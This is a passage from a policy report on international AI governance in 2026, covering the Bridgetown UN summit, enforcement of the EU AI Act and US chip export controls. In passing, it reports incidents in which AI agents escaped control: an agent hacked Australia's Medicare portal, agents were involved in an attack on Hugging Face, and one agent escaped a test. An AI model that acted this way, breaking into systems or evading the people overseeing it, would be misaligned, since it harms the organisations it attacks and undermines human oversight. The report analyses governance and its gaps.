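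The brief covers events between May and July 2026. The Medicare breach also happened in that period, but became public two days after the brief came out. OpenAI had known about it for at least 40 days when the Panel published. The Panel was assessing the loss of control over OpenAI's agents, but nothing required the company to tell it what else those agents had done.

### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. More than 250 people took part, some remotely. Before the meeting, the UN expected ministers from Norway and Finland, industry leaders, a senior US diplomat and experts from China, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The organisers left military AI off the agenda and did not plan to negotiate a joint text.

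At the summit, Guterres asked member states to develop, over the next year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by "independent, credible oversight" (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). This was probably his last large request on AI, as his term ends in December. He had warned in September that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026)), and he repeated the warning in Bridgetown.

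allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, minimum rules on transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. He wanted national systems to use the same terms and produce comparable results, so that a government without its own laboratory could rely on tests done in another country. He did not propose that all countries adopt identical laws.

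Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said three days earlier that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. This makes it easier for states to accept but leaves "oversight" with little meaning. An independent evaluator needs access to the model, and a voluntary framework cannot make a company grant it. The published proposals do not specify who would carry out the oversight or what would happen to a company that refused access. The timetable is also loose. Guterres himself asked for a finished framework within a year, but the appeal he read out asked states only to "begin discussions".

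The hosts issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of developing countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which would matter most in Africa and South America, where almost no country has such chips.

The UN is seeking about $3 billion in initial commitments for the capacity fund that Guterres had announced in Geneva, but the Call to Action names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung. If the fund spent all of this on chips at around $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, it could buy about 100,000 of them, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or training. OpenAI alone was using about 17 times as much compute at the end of 2025. The fund could still do a great deal for testing and emergency response, which need far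 less hardware. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The UN's network for AI skills already has 27 centres in five regions, WAM reports, and some of the money could go to them.

A brief on capacity that the Panel released the day before the summit gives a good reason for local testing. AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model that has learned to refuse a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language that its safety training barely covered, and testers in California or London would easily miss this.

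### Mottley's kill switch

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the most concrete demand of the day. When asked whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, she said yes. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. According to allAfrica, she said buyers should insist on it as "a condition of the sale".

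In Brussels, the same phrase means a switch controlled by the US government, whereas Mottley wants the customer to control it. A company could easily build such a switch because its customers' requests pass through servers that it controls or rents, and it could refuse all requests from Barbados within minutes. The Barbadian government could do something similar, though more crudely, by ordering local telecom operators to block the service.

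But the switch would not help the bank much. Australia had not bought the agent that got into its Medicare portal, or agreed to its use. An agent that attacked a bank in Bridgetown might also have no customer in Barbados, in which case there would be no sale to attach a condition to. Only the company, its cloud provider or the government of the country where the machines were running could stop it. Mottley's demand for compensation is broader, though a court in Barbados would still need a way to collect from a foreign company.

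Barbados also has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could decline to sell there on those terms. In a video message to the summit, Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued for a stronger version, in which companies would have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. A company would find it much harder to give up France and its neighbours than Barbados. According to allAfrica, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the Paris Call.

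The summit ended without a binding promise from any state or company. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from the United States or China and said it was still unclear which governments would formally join the Call to Action. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that Guterres will advise his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI. The next Secretary-General will inherit the one-year deadline. The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, about halfway through the one-year period.

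### Other forums with the same gap

Governments have also discussed AI in several forums outside the UN. The table compares the main ones with the UN's own bodies.

| | Members | Legal force | Inspection rights | Sanctions | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | 193 states adopted it | Not binding; states report on themselves | None | None | In use; the United States is about to leave UNESCO |
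| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | 40 experts; all UN members may attend the Dialogue | Not binding | None | None | Second Dialogue due in May 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | First signatories included the EU, the UK and the United States | Binds states that ratify it, once in force | None at international level | None | Open for signature; needs five ratifications to take effect |
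| G7 Hiroshima process (2023) | Seven states and the EU; companies can take part | Voluntary code for companies | None; companies describe their own practices | None | Reporting framework updated in May |
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | OECD members and some other states | Not binding | None | None | In use; last revised in 2024 |
| AI summits (since 2023) | 28 countries and the EU at first; 86 countries signed in 2026 | Voluntary declarations | None | None | Next summit in Geneva in 2027 |

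The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote the only treaty in the table. The treaty requires governments to make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, a government can either apply the treaty's own rules or address the risks another way. Governments can also exempt national security. Each party must have a domestic oversight mechanism and report to the other parties, but no international inspector checks the reports.

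The G7 process deals more directly with companies. Developers can answer questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann told a meeting in New Delhi in February that governments needed to coordinate transparency and incident reporting. The questionnaire helps with transparency, but answering it is voluntary. Political interest may also be fading. G7 ministers welcomed a new version of the reporting framework in May, but the leaders' texts from the June summit did not mention the process, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* points out.

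The AI summits have become less focused as they have gained members. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, the signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic harm" and promised to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI (Resilience Intel's *Bletchley Park the quest for AI safety* (2023)). The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 has three times as many signatories, including the United States and China, but it lists voluntary projects and contains no concrete commitment to regulate, according to Aletihad's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called its commitments "not completely inconsequential" (Dawn (2026)).

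### Failed regulators or working advisers?

Critics can fairly say that five years of UN work have not given anyone the power to inspect a data centre or stop a training run. The Panel's first report came 21 months after the Global Digital Compact, and companies released several generations of models in that time. The meetings may also have done some harm, because a government can sign a call to action and appear to have dealt with the problem while it puts off passing a law. Guterres conceded in Bridgetown that institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are not equipped for a shift of power from states to a few companies.

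Still, nobody asked these bodies to regulate, so it is odd to call them failed regulators. The Assembly told the Panel not to prescribe policy, and Gill ruled out regulation before the Bridgetown summit began. The United States did not want a regulator, and any states that did are to blame for not creating one.

The record is better when judged by what states did ask for. Countries outside the rich-country groups can now attend a regular meeting and draw on a common source of evidence, and the Bridgetown summit gave small states some influence over the agenda. Hickok and colleagues go further and call the UN "a leading force" in AI governance. They work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had proposed an international panel to the advisory body, and they offer more evidence of new institutions than of changed behaviour. It is hard to find a company that has altered a training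 run, or a government that has passed a law, because of anything the Panel wrote, but its first report is less than five months old, so it is too early to expect many examples.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the obvious precedent. It has no power over emissions, but its first report, in 1990, helped governments agree on a climate treaty two years later. Emissions have continued to rise since then, so both supporters and critics of such panels can cite it. The comparison is also imperfect because climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, while AI scientists often need a company's logs to find out what its agents did.

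The UN's Panel lacks information it needs even as an adviser. It could do its job much better if companies had to send it confidential reports of serious incidents, and it would not have to inspect or punish anyone. The UN cannot require American companies to report, so Congress would have to pass a law requiring it, although the US government voted against the appointment of the Panel's members.

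## The EU AI Act: binding rules for companies based elsewhere

The European Union (EU) has a binding law on AI models and an authority that can fine companies for breaking it, which no UN body has. But few frontier developers are based in the EU, the best known being Mistral AI in France. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, therefore applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever it is based. A company outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it to deal with the regulator. A company that refuses to comply could lose access to a market of about 450 million people.

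### Which models the Act covers

The Act's rules for model developers apply to "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The developer must document the model, give other companies the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

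Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk once training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run might achieve 40%. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 29 days, and 200,000 would reach it in a day and a half. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if it is unusually capable.

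The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, partly by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks. These risks include loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack. A developer that publishes the model's weights still has these duties.

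### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how thorough the tests must be or how many days a company has to report an incident. Independent experts filled in such details in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the Act. A company that does not sign must show this another way.

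Under the safety chapter, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it. If the Medicare breach had counted as one, the deadline would have been 17 August at the latest, 24 days before OpenAI emailed Australia. But the company would have had to report it to the EU, not to the Australian government.

The Code also requires companies to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking each risk, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. Clear responsibilities might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, when several teams each had part of the evidence.

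OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not among the first signatories. The Act still applies to companies that refuse to sign, though Meta had a point that a code is hardly voluntary if the regulator uses it as a benchmark.

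### What the Commission can do

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself, either through the model's ordinary interface or with access to its source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict the model's sale in Europe, withdraw it or recall it. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

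These inspection rights are narrower than the IAEA's. The Commission can search premises and question staff in cases involving certain AI systems, such as a chatbot from the company that made its underlying model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For the models themselves, it relies on requests and evaluations.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion, or eleven days' sales. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover.

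Losing the EU market would cost Alphabet far more than the fine. Europe, the Middle East and Africa together provided about 29% of its revenue in 2024, though the EU accounts for only part of that.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that must be wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many had to explain their training data and copyright policies. Developers of the most advanced models also had to describe their security, their use of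 outside testers and how they monitor a model after its release.

Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and several unnamed Chinese companies among the recipients of the August requests. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. All the companies answered the requests, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

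On 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

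Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own AI agents are doing.

| Power | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request information | August: more than 30 companies; 6 November: OpenAI and Anthropic again |
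| Evaluate a model | None; the AI Office is still working out its methods |
| Require a company to reduce a risk | None |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine a developer under the model rules | None |

In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. This was probably a preliminary inquiry, since a month later Virkkunen spoke of opening investigations as a possible next step. On 2 December the Commission also sent requests to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images. It used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, although an AI Act ban on such systems took effect the same day (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

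### Models that stay out of Europe

A company can avoid the Act by not offering a model in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a Llama model that could process images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. The British AI Security Institute tested it, but the Commission still had no access after four or five meetings with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission has since gained the right to demand access, but that right is of little use if a model isn't offered in Europe.

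The US government can also make a model unavailable in Europe. On 12 June Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them (Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026)). A threat by the Commission to ban the models would then have put little pressure on Anthropic, because they were already unavailable.

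Still, companies have often changed their conduct to keep European customers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later with age checks and a way for people to object to their data being used in training. Apple switched the iPhone to a USB-C charging port worldwide in 2023, over a year before an EU law required it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European rules the "Brussels effect".

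etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) provides a more recent example. The Commission fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, and in September the company changed how it displays search results. In all three cases, however, officials could look at the product and see whether the company had complied. They cannot do this with a training run in another country.

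### Training and testing abroad

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. Constantin describes lawyers who argue that this exclusion puts incidents during testing outside the Commission's authority, but Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so the phrase poorly describes an agent's accidental escape from a test.

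According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has a better argument about the Hugging Face attack because one of the two models involved was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. A developer must keep reducing a model's risks after it goes on sale. The argument is weaker for the unreleased model, which was mainly responsible. No court has ruled on the question yet.

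Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, it will depend heavily on what companies tell it. Today it has no independent way to measure how many FLOP a developer has used in an American data centre. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers ask EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results.

The US Food and Drug Administration has used market access to solve a similar problem. It inspects drug factories in India and China and can block imports from factories that refuse inspection. The EU could likewise make inspection abroad a condition of selling a model in Europe, although the host government would still have to permit the visit.

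The AI Office has begun to explore something similar. In November it invited experts to a January workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get much the same access as employees for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about what evaluators should see, how long they should stay and what a company may redact. When METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI, the company decided the answers to these questions.

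### A small office and an American objection

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan puts the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36 people, about one for each company that received a request in August. They can consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October. They also have a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and one well-placed whistleblower could tell them more than they would learn from months of correspondence. The Commission is also building its own secure facilities for testing models.

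The AI Office is small, but it can regulate large companies if they fear the consequences of giving it false answers. The possibility of being fined or losing access to the EU market should give them reason to, and Google's change to its search results suggests that such threats can work. But the Office has never fined a model developer or barred one from the market, so companies may still doubt that it will.

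The US government has objected to European penalties on American technology companies. President Trump threatened in early 2025 to retaliate against such penalties, according to Realitatea's *Uniunea Europeana incepe investitia masiva in inteligenta artificiala*. In December 2025 his administration banned Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States. The best American argument is that Europeans are writing rules for an industry that is mostly in another country, while American companies bear the cost. A European office that holds details of frontier models would also be an attractive target for spies.

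The EU fined Google after these threats, and Google changed its service anyway. European officials have been more cautious elsewhere. They postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Officially, this was because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow (Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)). The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, EU officials hope the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November will make a global agreement easier.

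### From the single market to a global condition

A global body could copy much of the Act's technical content without a market of its own. Governments could use the same definition of a serious incident, the same reporting form and the same tests. An international agency could also receive confidential reports from whistleblowers in any country. Guterres's proposed framework could start from these measures.

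The penalties would be much harder to copy. A company can challenge a Commission fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. If the fine stands, national courts can enforce payment against the company's assets in Europe. The company also wants to keep its customers there. A global body would have to rely on its members for both the courts and the market.

At the Bridgetown summit, Macron proposed making the principles of the Paris Call a condition of market access, which is one way for countries to bind companies based elsewhere. The Call came out of a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026. Developers promised to disclose known risks, support independent evaluations and prepare ways to shut models down. The signatories also want a public directory of non-sensitive test results and faster warnings about serious incidents.

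NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes Macron as saying he had secured "commitments from everyone". But only France, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain signed that day, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. The leaders of Britain and Japan took part without signing, as did the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The list of signatories had grown by the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, according to dpa-AFX. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed, but the French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

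The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is an encouraging precedent. Its members agreed to restrict trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with non-members, which gave other countries a reason to join. A similar group of large markets could make it very expensive for an AI company to refuse inspection. But France could not impose Macron's condition alone, because EU law governs the sale of AI models there. The list of participants in his meeting included no official EU representative.

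## US chip export controls: control of hardware by one state

The United States has come closer than any other government to controlling AI hardware. It can stop the most advanced AI chips from reaching buyers in other countries, even when a factory in Taiwan makes them, whereas the European Union can only close its own market to an AI company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls, which mainly target China.

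### How the controls work

BIS mostly uses speed to decide which chips to control. It calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, which is above the main limit of 4,800.

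The first controls, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it had high processing power and also exchanged data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia then designed the H800 for China, with slower links but nearly the same processing power as the H100. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the test of link speed and added a limit on performance density, which is roughly a chip's total processing performance divided by its area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that without this limit, buyers could have combined a larger number of small chips instead. Exporters need a licence to send restricted chips to China, and BIS's default was to refuse it.

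Under the "foreign direct product rule", a product from a foreign factory also needs an American licence if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or machines. TSMC cannot make advanced chips without them. Since October 2023 the rule has covered sales anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so a Chinese company cannot lawfully buy an H100 through a subsidiary in Singapore.

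The United States needs its allies' help to control exports of chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted some less advanced equipment, and BIS widened its own list, apparently to match theirs, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Since June 2025, Taiwan's government has required its companies to get a licence before supplying Huawei.

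US allies have a lot to lose from tighter export controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Under the Match Act, a bill now before Congress, US officials would negotiate with allies for a set period, and the administration would then impose tighter controls on the allies' companies anyway.

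### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips with few restrictions, and countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries, including Poland and Switzerland, faced a standard limit of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Under the rule, one government would have decided how much AI compute most countries could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

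The administration also changed its mind about individual chips. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the chip, which stopped sales, but it relented in July. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, whose TPP is almost seven times the H20's. Since January 2026 BIS has considered H200 applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia may send China at most half as many H200s as it ships to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the US government collects a 25% tariff on them in transit.

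US officials hoped that Chinese companies with access to older American chips would buy fewer from Huawei, slowing the growth of China's chip industry (Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, disagreed because he considered the chips a matter of "military warfare". In January 2026, his committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block licences to export such chips to China (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)).

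Then Beijing restricted the imports. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

The day before, BIS had also restricted the renting of chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they apparently could rent them in data centres abroad. Under the new rule, a supplier or data centre operator anywhere needs a licence if the data centre gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 750 H100s. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres.

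BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt if they report each month what they have sent and who will use it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a narrower exception.

The legal basis for the rental rule is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules. BIS now maintains that such rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

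### How many chips get through

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

The range is wide because the inputs themselves span wide ranges. Grunewald and Fist modelled resellers who buy through shell companies in other countries, and cloud companies that order chips in bulk and send some to China. For the resellers, they assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The lowest figures give about 7,800 chips a year and the highest give 1.8 million. The geometric midpoints, about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips a year each, give roughly 120,000. They produced the final distribution by drawing many random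 combinations of such inputs.

Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips it makes, but it said in March 2025 that the four largest American cloud companies had bought 1.3 million chips of the H100's generation in 2024. The CNAS median estimate of smuggled chips is about 11% of that, so smuggling on this scale would not have left American companies noticeably short. It mattered more in China, where smuggled chips made up an estimated 10% (range 1–40%) of the training capacity acquired that year.

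Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the estimate through 2025 and compared it with another by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
| Zakaria | Uses Grunewald and Fist | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
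| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The three estimates agree fairly well, but Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

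Epoch AI also estimated smuggling from a list of alleged cases, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has measured what share of smuggling is detected, so Epoch AI had to guess. Its central guess was about 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any allowance for false allegations, 300,000 detected chips would imply a total of 375,000 if the true share were 80%, and 3 million if it were 10%.

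Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro, an American server maker, over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China, and no court has yet ruled on the charges. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, but that gap does not prove that the rest went to China.

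Other prosecutions have been smaller. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving $390 million worth of servers. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged several people with sending chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

### Who checks the buyers

An inspection can fail to prevent smuggling because the chips can be moved afterwards. Grunewald and Fist describe an order of about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, for a company in eastern China. A broker helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre. The chips stayed there for some weeks in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them, and then went to China.

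BIS has very few people to prevent this. Its export control officers abroad visit foreign buyers to check that they still have the goods and use them as promised. There were 11 of these officers in 2025, according to an amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026). Grunewald and Fist report that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS made over 1,400 checks in 60 countries in the 2024 fiscal year, but these covered every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to chemicals. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also limit what BIS officers can do inside China.

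BIS asked Congress for money to raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to over 65 in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. The US Senate has also passed a bill that would pay informants 10–30% of the fines collected with their help (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). Rewards could produce better leads than many routine visits, since smuggling on this scale involves salespeople, brokers and warehouse staff who could report it.

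### Location by timed signals

Grunewald and Fist recommend location verification, a way for a chip to prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

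Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid answer from a chip after 10 milliseconds. The signal can have travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Hainan, China's southernmost island province, is over 1,900 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. The check reveals nothing about the chip owner's data.

The test gives only a maximum distance between the chip and the server. A slow answer may come from a chip in China or from one on a busy network in Malaysia. Timing must be very tight near a border, so a chip in a Hanoi data centre would have to answer a nearby server in under a millisecond. Someone who extracted the chip's key could also use it to answer from a device in Singapore while the chip was running in Shenzhen.

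A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet so that it does not respond to a location check. The seller then knows which customer to ask about the chip, but not where it is. Even a perfect location test would not show who was using a chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company training a model on rented chips in Malaysia.

The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The approved version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose timed signals, inspections or statements from the companies. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) notes that the bill does not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch.

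In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but not surprise ones. The Malaysian order supports this objection, because the broker only had to keep the chips in place until the risk of a visit had passed.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and others, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which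 can track chips' locations for US government audits.

Eastland reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act had not yet become law, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades.

### Delay and substitution in China

There is strong evidence that the controls have limited China's compute. The founder of DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the V3 and R1 models, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Of 22 notable models built entirely in China by early 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. The black market is also evidence of scarcity. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States, whereas Epoch AI later put the resale price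 at up to twice the manufacturer's. This suggests that smuggling became harder or demand grew faster, though the two sources measured prices differently.

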